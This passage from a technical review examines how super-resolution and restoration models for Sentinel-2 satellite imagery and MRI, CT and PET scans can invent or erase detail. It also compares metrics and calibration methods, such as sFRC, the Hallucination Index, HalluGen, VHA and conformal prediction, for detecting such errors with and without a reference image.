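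The reference image can also distort the scores. All three models in the first test appeared to hallucinate more when the reference came from the VENµS satellite, whose images are blurrier than expected for 5 m pixels. A real edge that the model restores correctly can count as hallucination if the reference is too blurred to show it. In the Hanoi study, interpolation, which adds no detail, had a hallucination score of 24%. The trained methods scored between 27% and 30%, so most of their scores can't have come from invented structures.

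### Sentinel-2 images at 2.5 m and 1 m

Diffusion models can now increase the resolution of Sentinel-2 images from 10 m to 2.5 m over large areas. Donike and colleagues used OpenSR-test to check their model's images for consistency and correct detail. Accuracy varied little between continents but was much lower for towns than for water, grassland or farmland. They did not test whether the images improve any practical task, though they say only such a test could conclusively prove the images' value. Iagaru and colleagues have since tried one of their own hallucination checks on a diffusion model for the same fourfold super-resolution task.

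In DiffFuSR, Sarmad and colleagues extend the enlargement to 12 of Sentinel-2's color bands, some of which have pixels as large as 60 m. A diffusion model first sharpens the red, green and blue bands, and a second network uses the result to sharpen the others. When shrunk back to the original size, the second network's output agreed well with the original data, with a PSNR of about 32 dB compared with 23 dB for an older method. This checks only consistency. If the diffusion model invents a road, the second network may copy it into all the other bands, so agreement between bands is not evidence that the road exists. Like Donike and colleagues, they did not test the method on any practical task.

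Developers can also build consistency with the input image into a model. According to the ESA Φ-lab, the last layer of its SEN2SR models combines the low frequencies of the Sentinel-2 image with the high frequencies of the network's output. The result matches the original when reduced to the original resolution, so the model can't change the overall brightness of a field. It can still misplace a shed, because moving the shed within a single Sentinel-2 pixel leaves that pixel's average unchanged.

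In October 2026, Chen and colleagues released CrossVAR, which increases the resolution of Sentinel-2 images tenfold, to 1 m. It is mainly an autoregressive model, which builds an image in a sequence of predictions. For each area 400 m across, it predicts nine grids of codes, from a single code up to 25 by 25, and each grid depends on the coarser ones. Each code in the finest grid corresponds to a patch of ground 16 m wide. A small diffusion model then corrects for what the codes could not represent.

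On 3,015 test scenes, CrossVAR reached a PSNR of 27.6 dB, compared with 25.3 dB for Thera, the next best method, and 23.3 dB for the retrained Satlas GAN. CrossVAR also had the best SSIM, LPIPS and FID. A diffusion model trained on the same pairs reached only 16.1 dB, which fits Kopeć and colleagues' finding that diffusion models have difficulty learning from image pairs from two different sensors.

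Chen and colleagues also measured the power spectrum. At periods of about 7 to 20 m, which are too fine for Sentinel-2 to resolve, CrossVAR produced about 66% of the power in the reference images, while Thera and the other non-generative networks produced 4% to 9%. The GAN had slightly more power than CrossVAR but a much lower PSNR, so CrossVAR probably put more of its detail in the right place. Its higher PSNR could also come partly from better colors and broad shapes, since neither PSNR nor the power spectrum separately measures whether fine detail is in the right position.

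Size may also explain part of CrossVAR's gain over Thera, because CrossVAR has about 1.2 billion parameters and Thera about 6 million. Chen and colleagues split the scenes at random into training and test sets, with centres at least 3 km apart, so a test scene may contain the same style of housing as a nearby training scene. CrossVAR produces almost exactly the same image on every run, so comparing runs can't show which details are uncertain.

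The researchers did not test the images on a practical task. They recommend the images for visual interpretation and for mapping the general layout, but not for measuring individual objects smaller than 10 m.

### Low-field MRI and thick CT slices

Medical super-resolution often has to deal with noise as well. A portable MRI scanner may work at 0.064 tesla, while most hospital scanners use 1.5 or 3 tesla. The weaker field gives a much weaker signal, so the scanner measures larger blocks of tissue, called voxels, to collect more signal, but the images are still noisier than hospital scans. A voxel of 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 mm has nearly 13 times the volume of a 1 mm cube. A round lesion 2 mm across fills less than a third of such a voxel, so it loses more than two thirds of its contrast. If the boundary between two slices splits it evenly, less than a sixth of the contrast remains in each voxel.

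Training pairs for low-field MRI have the same weaknesses as satellite pairs. Developers can simulate low-field scans by blurring hospital scans and adding noise, but the relative brightness of tissues also changes at low field, which simple blurring doesn't reproduce. They can instead scan the same people on both machines, but the head is in a different position each time, so the images may not line up. If a lesion has almost the same brightness as its surroundings at low field, a network has too little contrast to work from and may show healthy tissue in its place.

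Taking more scans can help, as it does with satellites. Thick-slice scans taken in three different directions are each blurred along a different axis, so combining them recovers some real detail if the patient keeps still.

In CT, artificial pairs are more realistic. A scanner can often reconstruct thin slices from the same raw data as thick ones, and averaging five neighbouring 1 mm slices closely imitates one 5 mm slice, with no difference in date or position. A model that reverses this averaging has to produce five values from each one. Suppose a 3 mm lung nodule is 880 HU brighter than the lung around it. At the nodule's centre, the thick slice shows 60% of that difference, or 528 HU, wherever the nodule lies within the slice. The nodule is easy to see, but the model can only guess where it lies within the slice's thickness unless the nodule extends into the next slice.

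There is little direct evidence on small lesions. Kc and colleagues' CT network, which increased resolution fourfold within each slice, produced a false plaque-like spot, but the study did not test lesion detection. In Njølstad and colleagues' liver study, reducing noise in low-dose scans did not help readers find more small metastases, which is also a reason for caution. Enhancing low-field scans poses a similar problem, because a clearer image doesn't replace signal that the scanner never collected.

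### When plausible detail is harmless

Invented texture does little harm in images meant only for display or in maps of broad land cover. *InfScene-SR* (2026) tested a program trained on real high-resolution images to map patches of iceplant, a ground-covering plant. Its intersection over union (IoU) was 75.5% on super-resolved images and 75.8% on real ones. It reached 72.5% on images enlarged by plain interpolation, so this task needed little fine detail.

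Field boundaries are harder to recover, but a long edge crosses many pixels, which together indicate where it runs. Mühlhaus, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Super-Resolution Models for Real-World Sentinel-2 Applications*, report that super-resolution improved the detection of field boundaries. Their models only doubled the resolution, which requires much less guessing than a tenfold enlargement. Benchmarks such as GeoSR-Bench, from *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026), now test super-resolution on several practical tasks.

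Counting buildings in super-resolved satellite images is much less reliable than measuring built-up area, because a model may get the area right and the number of buildings wrong. Assessing damage is even riskier. Most roofs in the training images are intact, so if the coarse image doesn't clearly show a small hole in a roof, the model is likely to draw the roof as complete. Comparing super-resolved images from before and after a disaster can also show damage that didn't happen, because small differences in light or noise may lead the model to draw the same house differently.

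Measuring lesions in a scan requires similar care. If a model makes a 5 mm nodule appear 1 mm too tall, its measured volume rises by 20%, and a doctor comparing the scan with an earlier one could mistake the error for growth.

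## Checking a restored image against a reference

Researchers who test a restoration model usually have a reference image of the same scene, such as a full-dose or fully sampled scan. Comparing the two images should reveal a false nodule or a missing vessel if the metric is sensitive to errors that small. PSNR and SSIM often are not, because they average over the whole image.

### How an average hides a lesion

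Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated how much PSNR falls when a model erases a lesion. If the lesion fills a fraction f of the brain, and the squared error inside it is r times the squared error elsewhere, the fall in decibels is

ΔPSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

A small stroke of 100 mm³ is about 5.8 mm wide and fills one part in 14,000 of a 1.4-litre brain. If the error ratio r is 100, erasing the stroke lowers PSNR by 0.03 dB, which is probably less than the difference between two competing methods in a typical paper. Erasing a 5 mm³ bleed lowers it by less than 0.002 dB. These figures assume a value for r, so they show how little PSNR can change when a lesion is erased, but not how often models erase one. If PSNR were measured only within a 20 mm cube around the stroke, the same error would lower it by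 3.5 dB.

SSIM has the same weakness because it averages the scores of many small windows. If a false structure lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.45 in 400 of the 65,536 windows in a slice, the overall SSIM falls by only 0.003.

Squared error also doesn't reflect the direction of a mistake, so making a bright lesion 50 units too dark adds as much error as making healthy tissue 50 units too bright. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated radiology images, cites findings by Dohmen and colleagues that PSNR and SSIM both underestimated blurring, and that PSNR depended strongly on how the brightness values were scaled.

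Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction. They recorded 84 as using a pixel score, and for 60 of those they recorded no reader assessment, uncertainty estimate or perceptual measure. These counts come largely from titles and abstracts, so actual practice may be better. No study used a benchmark assembled for acute stroke or bleeding, and if no reference scan contains a stroke, even a perfect score can't show whether a model would erase one.

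### Comparing the positions of waves

Matching power spectra do not show that structures are in the right place. If an image consists of one wave and a model shifts it sideways, its power stays the same, but its correlation with the original becomes cos(2πfd), where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel and d is the shift in pixels. For a one-pixel shift, the correlation is 0.98 at a frequency of 1/32, 0.71 at 1/8 and zero at 1/4. At the Nyquist frequency it is −1, because every light stripe lies where a dark one should be.

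Fourier ring correlation (FRC) measures this kind of agreement. All the waves with about the same spatial frequency form a ring in the Fourier transform, and the FRC of two images on ring q is

FRC(q) = Σ F₁ · F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

where F₁ and F₂ are the two Fourier transforms, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers the waves in the ring. The value is 1 if the waves have the same positions and relative strengths, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Electron microscopists use FRC to estimate resolution, by comparing two separate recordings of one object and finding the frequency at which they stop agreeing.

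The division in the formula cancels any difference in overall strength. If a model halves the strength of every wave in a ring, the FRC stays at 1 even though the detail has faded. The power spectrum would show the fading, so the two measures complement each other.

### How sFRC flags a patch

Kc and colleagues adapted this measure to search for local errors. Their method, scanning Fourier ring correlation or sFRC, works as follows:

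1. Cut the restored image and the reference into matching patches.
2. Calculate the FRC curve for each pair of patches.
3. Find the frequency at which the curve falls to a fixed correlation threshold. This is the crossing frequency.
4. Flag the patch if its crossing frequency is at or below a second limit, the hallucination threshold.

A low crossing frequency means the two patches stop matching at a fairly coarse level of detail. Raising the hallucination threshold toward the Nyquist frequency makes the test stricter, because the patches then have to match in finer detail to pass.

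The researchers set the hallucination threshold by marking patches known to contain errors, calculating the crossing frequency of each, and choosing a value just above the highest. For the CT super-resolution GAN, which they call SRGAN, they consulted a medical officer and then marked three types of error in five slices: plaque-like spots, false indentations and distortions of small structures. A threshold of 0.35 cycles per mm caught almost all of these errors. They then relaxed it to 0.33, which still caught all three types.

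Patch size also affects the results. In patches at least 96 pixels wide, correctly restored tissue tended to outweigh a small error. Patches of 32 pixels or less caused more false alarms, probably because each ring contains fewer waves and chance has a larger effect. The CT tests used 64-pixel patches and a correlation threshold of 0.5.

### Why the test looks at middle frequencies

Kc and colleagues expected false structures mainly at middle frequencies, above those that the measurement records and below those that noise hides. A short calculation shows why the highest frequencies make a poor test. If a restored patch is perfect and free of noise, but the reference is noisy, their correlation is

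√(S / (S + N))

where S is the power of the real structure in a ring and N is the power of the noise. The correlation falls below 0.5 once the noise has more than three times the power of the structure. A test at the highest frequencies would therefore flag nearly every patch, including perfect ones.

For the fourfold CT task, Kc and colleagues examined the band between a quarter and a half of the Nyquist frequency, where each wave spans four to eight pixels. The false structures they had marked were clearly visible there. The group suggests a higher band for sharp, low-noise images such as electron micrographs, and a lower one for low-field MRI.

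Khayatkhoei and Elgammal were most concerned about GANs at the highest frequencies, which sFRC largely leaves out. In a noisy scan, errors there may matter less than their theory suggests, since the reference contains little reliable structure at those frequencies. Errors in structures several pixels wide can be more serious and easier to verify. But sFRC can't confirm that the finest detail is correct, and a patch that passes may still contain errors at frequencies above the hallucination threshold.

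In the CT test, that threshold was quite low, at 0.33 cycles per mm (a period of about 3 mm). The coarse image could already represent frequencies up to 0.26 cycles per mm. With 64-pixel patches, frequency steps are about 0.033 cycles per mm apart, so a patch could pass if the model restored only about two steps of new detail. When Kc and colleagues varied the threshold, the share of flagged patches was close to zero at 0.25 and rose steadily toward 0.5.

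### Results for CT and MRI

The CT test used 188 slices from one patient, or 12,032 patches. The scanner data were reconstructed with a smooth filter and with a sharp one, which keeps more fine detail and noise. SRGAN had been trained only on smooth images from six other patients, so the sharp images were a distribution shift. Kc and colleagues also applied the thresholds they had set for SRGAN to SR-WGAN, a GAN with a different generator and training loss.

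The MRI test used four brain slices from the children's scans on which Bhadra and colleagues had tested their U-Net. The table compares the U-Net with the standard inverse Fourier transform and with total variation, the conventional method that favours images with few changes in brightness.

| Method | Test images | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Share of patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic enlargement | Smooth CT | 33.9 | 0.904 | 0.368 |
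| SRGAN | Smooth CT | 36.7 | 0.945 | 0.037 |
| SR-WGAN | Smooth CT | 39.9 | 0.970 | 0.042 |
| Bicubic enlargement | Sharp CT | 32.9 | 0.818 | 0.390 |
| SRGAN | Sharp CT | 33.7 | 0.860 | 0.065 |
| SR-WGAN | Sharp CT | 36.1 | 0.878 | 0.075 |
| Inverse Fourier transform | Full MRI data | 30.5 | 0.96 | 0.010 |
| Inverse Fourier transform | Twofold faster MRI | 29.2 | 0.95 | 0.112 |
| Inverse Fourier transform | Threefold faster MRI | 27.7 | 0.92 | 0.306 |
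| U-Net | Threefold faster MRI | 28.2 | 0.93 | 0.219 |
| Total variation | Threefold faster MRI | 28.1 | 0.93 | 0.214 |

The GANs restored far more of the CT detail than bicubic interpolation did. On smooth images, sFRC flagged about a tenth as many patches for SRGAN as for bicubic interpolation. Few or none of the bicubic flags can be invented anatomy of the kind a GAN produces, because interpolation is not trained on other scans. They more likely reflect aliasing or detail that the coarse image had lost.

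SRGAN's share of flagged patches was about three quarters higher on the sharp images than on the smooth ones. In one patch, it added false indentations to the sharp version but restored the smooth version more faithfully. In another sharp slice, it turned fat into what looked like air, a potentially serious error because radiologists look for small amounts of air in unexpected places. Extra noise in the sharp reference images may also explain part of the difference, because noise lowers the correlation.

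SR-WGAN had a PSNR 2 to 3 dB higher than SRGAN, yet sFRC flagged more of its patches (502 vs. 451 on smooth images and 901 vs. 787 on sharp ones). PSNR alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of local accuracy. But the difference in flagged patches is modest and comes from one patient. At least one of SR-WGAN's flagged patches appeared to be a false alarm, and Kc and colleagues could not tell whether the model made more errors or sFRC raised more false alarms.

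In MRI, the share of flagged patches rose as the scan collected less data. At threefold acceleration, the U-Net lowered the share from 0.306 to 0.219, but this was still about twice the share for the standard method at twofold acceleration. Total variation did about as well, with 42 flagged patches compared with 43 for the U-Net, so these errors are not specific to neural networks. The sample was only 196 patches from four slices.

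For MRI, Kc and colleagues tuned sFRC on a separate slice so that its flags overlapped as much as possible with the false structures in Bhadra and colleagues' null-space and error maps. They chose 48-pixel patches, a correlation threshold of 0.75 and a hallucination threshold of 0.16 cycles per pixel for the U-Net. On the four test slices, sFRC and the maps agreed on most regions. Both missed a patch in which the grey matter was too thick and the white matter too narrow. sFRC detected a brain fold that the U-Net had erased and the maps had missed, but it missed damage to the fornix, a bundle of nerve fibres, in a total-variation image. The FDA's catalogue entry for sFRC describes the overlap as full, which these results don't support.

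### Sparse-view CT at two settings

Kc and colleagues also tried sFRC on PAIL, a recent CT method that combines trained networks with a model of the scanner. PAIL reconstructed a slice from only 36 views. sFRC flagged nothing with 64-pixel patches and a hallucination threshold of 0.33 cycles per mm, but it flagged several regions with 48-pixel patches and a threshold of 0.50.

A medical officer helped compare those regions with the full scan. The regions contained real errors, including a smoothed inner bowel wall, false dark bands and a missing boundary between muscles. PAIL had therefore restored coarser structures well enough to pass, but not finer ones. A clean result in this trial also depended on the settings, but the patch size and the threshold both changed, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

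### What a flag can and cannot establish

sFRC locates a mismatch but does not identify its kind. Its flagged patches included added vessels, erased features, merged structures and plain over-smoothing. OpenSR-test, the satellite benchmark, at least separates omission from hallucination. With sFRC, someone has to inspect each patch to find out whether the model lost a detail or invented one.

sFRC also flags ordinary image defects. Kc and colleagues degraded a CT slice with blur, geometric distortion, missing viewing angles and the noise of a 5% dose scan. With the threshold from the super-resolution test, sFRC flagged most patches in every case. They warn that leftover noise could cause false alarms in denoising and suggest adjusting the width of the rings. For visible defects from conventional reconstruction, they recommend ordinary whole-image scores.

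sFRC also missed several false structures in one CT slice, apparently because each was spread over more than one patch. It flagged the same regions in nearby slices, so Kc and colleagues recommend running it on a whole stack of slices.

The five slices used for tuning came from the same patient as the CT test images. The reported rates therefore don't come from a fully independent test, although sFRC also found types of error that nobody had marked during tuning. Reviewing flagged patches with a medical officer gives some idea of how many alarms are real. Measuring how many errors sFRC misses would require experts to label the unflagged patches too, and nobody has yet done this on a large scale. The trials did not include diffusion models.

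Finally, sFRC needs a reference that lines up closely with the restored image. The CT super-resolution test met this condition because Kc and colleagues made each coarse image from its own reference. Images from two different satellites often don't line up that closely. If waves in all directions are equally strong, a shift of half a Sentinel-2 pixel lowers the correlation of an otherwise perfect image to about 0.47 at the highest frequency Sentinel-2 can represent. With a threshold of 0.5, that image would fail before the test reached any new detail.

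### The Hallucination Index

Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, proposed a single score for how far a generative model's outputs differ from the true image with ordinary noise added to it. They reason that this noise degrades the image but cannot introduce hallucinations, because no trained model is involved. They add enough noise to match the apparent quality of the model's output.

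The score is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions:

H = √(1 − ∫ √(p(x) · q(x)) dx)

where p is the distribution of restored images over repeated measurements of one scene and q is the distribution of noisy true images. H is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For a single pixel, if both distributions are bell curves with standard deviation σ and their averages differ by δ, this becomes

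H = √(1 − exp(−δ² / (8σ²)))

An error equal to σ gives an H of 0.34, and an error of 4σ gives 0.93. As σ approaches zero, H approaches 1 for any nonzero error. This explains a limitation that Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge, that a model designed to produce noiseless images always scores 100%, however small its mistakes.

The index was tested on 1,000 electron microscope images of brain tissue, with 64 simulated noisy measurements of each and five noise levels. The restoration model was a type of diffusion model that starts from the noisy measurement and can stop early. Running it for longer reduced the squared error but raised the index. Less noisy measurements lowered both. Stopping early, which leaves some noise in the image, may therefore limit hallucination.

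The evidence that the index measures hallucination is fairly limited. In the error images, structured patterns grew stronger as the index rose, but the study did not compare the scores with errors labelled by experts. The calculation also assumes that the outputs follow a bell curve and that their noise is the same everywhere, which does not fit a false structure in one place well.

A single score also doesn't show where an error is. On the MRI slices in the sFRC test, the average Hellinger distance was 0.230 for the U-Net at threefold acceleration and 0.264 for the standard reconstruction from full data. Lower is better, so the U-Net images scored better despite having far more local errors.

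In *DREAM*, a position paper on nuclear medicine, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) suggest calculating the index in small regions of a PET scan and matching the noise by measuring it in a uniform area, such as part of the liver. In their example, a diffusion model produced clearer anatomy than a U-Net but also more false content, and its index was higher. They note that nobody has established what value would be unsafe, and that noise in PET does not follow the simple pattern the method assumes. Their definition of hallucination excludes lost lesions, so lesions could still be lost even when the hallucination rate is low.

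### Making hallucinations on purpose

These tests are hard to judge without images in which the errors are known, and labelling errors by hand is unreliable. In *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images, and their agreement was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

HalluGen creates the errors deliberately, so their locations are known. It starts from a diffusion model that normally moves the image toward agreement with the measurement at every step. Inside a chosen patch, it does the opposite:

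x_(t−1) = μ(x_t) − λ∇‖(1 − m) ⊙ (y − f(x̂))‖² + γ∇‖m ⊙ (y − f(x̂))‖² + noise

Here μ(x_t) is the diffusion model's usual next image, x̂ is its current estimate of the clean image, and m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. The λ term increases agreement with the measurement y outside the patch, and the γ term reduces it inside. The diffusion model keeps the result looking like a brain. A larger γ makes the error more severe.

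This produces what Kim and colleagues call intrinsic hallucinations, which a consistency check could detect. To produce extrinsic hallucinations, they keep the whole image consistent with the measurement and push the patch away from the true image instead.

One study used two methods to produce altered restorations of 1,450 brain MRI slices that had been degraded to resemble low-field scans. With an ordinary restoration of each slice, this gave 4,350 images. Two experts tried to tell the altered images from the ordinary restorations and were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The errors were still substantial, since the overlap between tissue maps of the restored and true images was 0.86 for ordinary restorations but about 0.36 inside the altered patches.

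Kim and colleagues then measured how well common scores separate altered from unaltered images. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

| Score | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Real restorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
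| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

SHAFE is their own score. A pretrained network, such as ResNet50 or DINOv3, extracts features from matching patches of the two images, and SHAFE averages the differences with extra weight on the largest:

SHAFE = Σ w_i · δ_i, with w_i = exp(δ_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(δ_j/τ)

where δ_i is the difference in patch i and τ controls how strongly the worst patches dominate. Suppose 99 patches differ by 0.1 and one differs by 0.9. The plain average is 0.108, but with τ at 0.1, SHAFE is 0.87. This largely avoids the dilution that affects PSNR.

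The last column of the table comes from 300 hand-labelled outputs of three existing restoration models. SHAFE with DINOv3 remained useful on these outputs, but the ResNet50 version did no better than PSNR. A metric that works on artificial hallucinations may therefore fail on real ones. The hand labels are also uncertain, because the two experts had agreed so little.

Kim and colleagues used the same collection to train a detector that needs only the restored image and the measurement. Its AUC was 0.91 for intrinsic hallucinations, 0.77 for extrinsic ones and 0.73 for real restorations. However, HalluGen places errors in patches with varied brightness and does not reliably create them in uniform areas, so the collection provides little evidence about a faint lesion in otherwise even tissue.

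### Asking questions about both images

*VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) compares what the true image and the restored image depict. It uses a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. The model writes short questions and answers about the true image, such as the words on a sign or the texture of a wall, and then does the same for the restored image. The questions cover scenes, objects, text, color, edges and texture.

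For each answer a to a question q, the method calculates how much an image raises the answer's probability:

s(image) = average log p(a | image, q) − average log p(a | q)

where the average is over the words or parts of words in the answer. Two scores follow:

- F is the average of s(true) − s(restored), over questions about the true image.
- R is the average of max(s(restored) − s(true) − 0.5, 0), over questions about the restored image.

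F rises when the restored image has lost or changed something, and R rises when it contains something the true image doesn't support. Answers with too little support from their own source image count as zero. VHA's final score is F + R. Because a researcher can also examine F, R and the individual questions separately, VHA separates lost from invented detail better than sFRC does.

To validate VHA, Ryou and colleagues enlarged 90 photographs fourfold with each of six generative models. Two hundred people rated the resulting 540 images for hallucination, with about 20 ratings per image. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.62 for VHA, 0.16 for PSNR and 0.01 for SSIM. Asking the vision-language model that VHA uses for a direct rating gave 0.50. VHA+, a small network trained to predict VHA's scores, reached 0.66 and took 17 milliseconds per image pair, compared with 101 seconds for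 VHA.

VHA is better suited to objects than to fine structure. Using only the questions about scenes, objects and text gave a correlation of 0.54, while using only those about color, edges and texture gave 0.20. The raters judged everyday photographs, and Ryou and colleagues did not test scans or satellite images. A model may miss a 3 mm nodule even if it can detect that a building has become a rock formation.

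VHA and sFRC also rank plain interpolation very differently. Bicubic enlargement scored better than all six generative models on both of VHA's photograph test sets, but in the CT test, sFRC flagged it about nine times as often as it flagged the GANs on smooth images. The images differed, and the two methods also emphasize different errors. Bicubic enlargement loses fine detail, which sFRC penalizes, but it rarely changes one object into another.

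Ryou and colleagues also used VHA+ to retrain one of the super-resolution models. On one test set, the model's VHA+ score improved by 31%, but its full VHA score improved by only 7%. The model had probably learned partly to produce images that score well on the small network, so a gain in a score used for training should be confirmed with a separate test.

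## Checking a restored image when there is no reference

When a hospital takes a fast or low-dose scan in place of a full one, it has no full scan to compare with the restored image. Most super-resolved satellite images also lack a reference. Some checks are still possible, and the simplest needs only the measurement and the forward model. Others need a model that can produce many restorations, earlier cases with references, or a large collection of other images.

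### Consistency with the measurement

To check consistency, a user passes the restored image x̂ through the forward model f and compares the result with the recorded data y. If there are m measured values and the noise has standard deviation σ, a convenient summary is

c = (1/m) · Σ (f(x̂) − y)² / σ²

The true scene gives a value close to 1. A much larger value means the image conflicts with the data, and a much smaller one means the model has reproduced the noise along with the scene.

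Like PSNR, this average can hide a small error. In a coarse satellite image of 128 × 128 pixels, noise alone makes c vary by about 0.011. A false structure that causes an error of ten times the noise in one coarse pixel raises c by only 0.006. But that pixel would be obvious on a map of the differences, so the map is worth examining too.

The check catches false details that the instrument would have recorded if they were real. Suppose a model invents a roof that covers four of the 16 fine pixels in a Sentinel-2 pixel, and the roof's reflectance is 30 percentage points higher than the soil's. A real roof would have raised the reflectance of the Sentinel-2 pixel by 7.5 percentage points, so the check can detect the error. If the model instead moves a real roof within the pixel, the average stays the same and the check misses it. In MRI, the check covers only the k-space lines that the scanner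 measured.

In denoising, the difference between the input and the output is what the model removed. It should look like pure noise, so a visible vessel or organ outline in it means the model removed real detail. If the noise were 20 HU and independent from pixel to pixel, a removed 10 HU lesion covering 100 pixels would stand out in the difference, because averaging over the lesion reduces the noise to 2 HU. If the lesion covered only nine pixels, the noise after averaging would still be almost 7 HU, and the loss could easily go unnoticed.

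A user also needs to know f and the noise level. Iagaru and colleagues had no reliable noise level for their MRI data, so they had to choose a cutoff. Some models, such as SEN2SR, pass by design because they copy the low frequencies from the input. For these models, a pass is little evidence that the detail they add is correct.

### The spread of repeated restorations

A diffusion model gives different results from run to run, so the standard deviation of those results at each pixel can serve as an uncertainty map, which is brighter where the results differ more.

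A small number of runs can miss a rare result. If a lesion appears in 5% of a model's restorations, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 runs will show it. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The map also treats each pixel separately, so a bright area could mean either a lesion that appears in only some runs or an edge that shifts slightly between them.

In their paper on nuclear medicine, Xia and colleagues describe a distinction from research on language models between errors that change with the random seed and systematic errors, which may come from flawed training data. Repeated sampling can reveal only the first kind, so more runs don't help if the model is biased. If a model has learned to replace a rare lesion with healthy tissue, every run may show healthy tissue, and the map will show little variation there even though the image is wrong.

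In *CUTE-MRI*, Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading the spread can be. They simulated MRI scans that collect data in stages and stop once the uncertainty is low enough. At each stage, a generative model produced 20 reconstructions, and a second network outlined the anatomy in each. They used the outlines to calculate the volume of cartilage behind the kneecap, or the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat.

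If the samples are reliable and follow a bell curve, the true value should fall within one standard deviation of their average about 68% of the time. When the scans stopped, it fell within that range in only 17.6% of knee cases and 20.0% of heart cases. The knee samples were so similar that every knee scan had stopped at the first stage, at 32-fold acceleration.

### Calibrating the intervals

Conformal prediction corrects such intervals by measuring how wrong the model was in earlier cases that do have references. Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, introduced this approach for restored images. Their network outputs a value x̂ for each pixel, along with rough error margins l below it and u above it. Calibration then multiplies all the margins by one number, λ:

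[x̂ − λl, x̂ + λu]

They choose the smallest λ for which the share of true pixel values outside their intervals in the calibration images, plus a safety allowance for the limited number of images, is at most 10%. The simplest formula for the allowance is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of images and δ is the accepted risk that the calibration set was unrepresentative. With δ at 10% and the 3,474 calibration slices in their knee MRI test, the allowance is 1.8 percentage points. With 100 slices it would be 10.7 points, which is already over the 10% limit, although tighter formulas give a smaller allowance.

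The intervals met the target in this test, at fourfold acceleration. In one example, the intervals were wide around a false structure in the knee image. The network was a U-Net, but the method works with any model.

The calculation is easier to follow for a single number, such as cartilage volume. For each calibration patient, Fischer and colleagues divide the error of the estimate by the standard deviation of the samples:

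score = |true value − estimate| / standard deviation

They sort the n scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the allowed error rate. With 99 patients and an allowed error rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest score. If a new patient is comparable to the other 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. If the 90th smallest score is 3, the interval for the new patient extends three standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

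In the MRI simulation, calibration made the scans run longer. The average knee scan stopped at about fourfold acceleration instead of 32-fold, and the average error in cartilage volume fell from 0.91 to 0.42 cm³. The intervals now contained the true value in 61.1% of knee cases and 85.7% of heart cases, still below the 90% target.

Fischer and colleagues suspect that the calibration and test patients differed. Another problem is that they had only ten calibration patients for the knee and five for the heart. With five patients, the calibration rule requires the sixth smallest score, which doesn't exist, and even using the largest of the five guarantees only 83% coverage. The stopping rule may also have contributed, because it stops when the interval happens to be narrow.

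### What the guarantee leaves out

With a 10% allowance, about 6,550 of the 65,536 pixels in a 256 × 256 image can lie outside their intervals. If each pixel is 1 mm wide, a lesion 10 mm across covers about 80 pixels, so every pixel of the lesion could be outside its interval without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only on average over many images.

Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can hold even if the intervals systematically miss the most difficult pixels, so they also compare error rates between pixels with narrow and wide intervals. *QUTCC* (2025) lets the correction vary across the image, which makes the intervals narrower. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) applies calibrated intervals to MRI and notes that earlier uncertainty maps had no statistical guarantee. However, intervals for individual pixels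 don't show whether a lesion is real.

A mask that marks untrustworthy areas is easier to use. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, calibrate such a mask for any generative model, including one available only through an online service.

Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution*, also changed the guarantee so that it limits the share of wrong pixels that the mask fails to flag, rather than the share of all pixels that are wrong. A small network predicts the error at each pixel, and the mask covers pixels whose predicted error is above a threshold set by calibration.

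They tested this on super-resolved surgical images, using a non-generative model and allowing 10% of the wrong pixels to go unflagged. At twofold enlargement, the mask covered 2.7% of the image on average and missed 10.8% of the wrong pixels. At fourfold enlargement, it covered 4.0% and missed 9.6%. This guarantee is more useful for small structures, but it applies to the wrong pixels pooled from all the images, so one small lesion could still go entirely unflagged. In these tests, a pixel also counted as wrong only if its error was at least about 8% of the full brightness range, so a model could erase a fainter lesion without producing any wrong pixels.

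### Intervals for a score or a diagnosis

Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems*, argue that pixel maps do not measure uncertainty about structures that span many pixels, such as tumours. They instead calculate a guaranteed limit on how poor the image's overall quality score could be. A generative model produces 32 possible versions of the scan. The method scores the restored image against each one as if that version were the reference, takes a pessimistic value from the 32 scores, and corrects it using calibration cases.

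The team used this limit to decide when a simulated knee scan had collected enough data. The score was DISTS, a measure of structure and texture that had agreed best with radiologists' ratings in a comparison of 35 metrics. Scans stopped at an average of nearly fourfold acceleration, while a limit not adjusted to the individual scan allowed only twofold. However, a good score for the whole image doesn't rule out a missing lesion.

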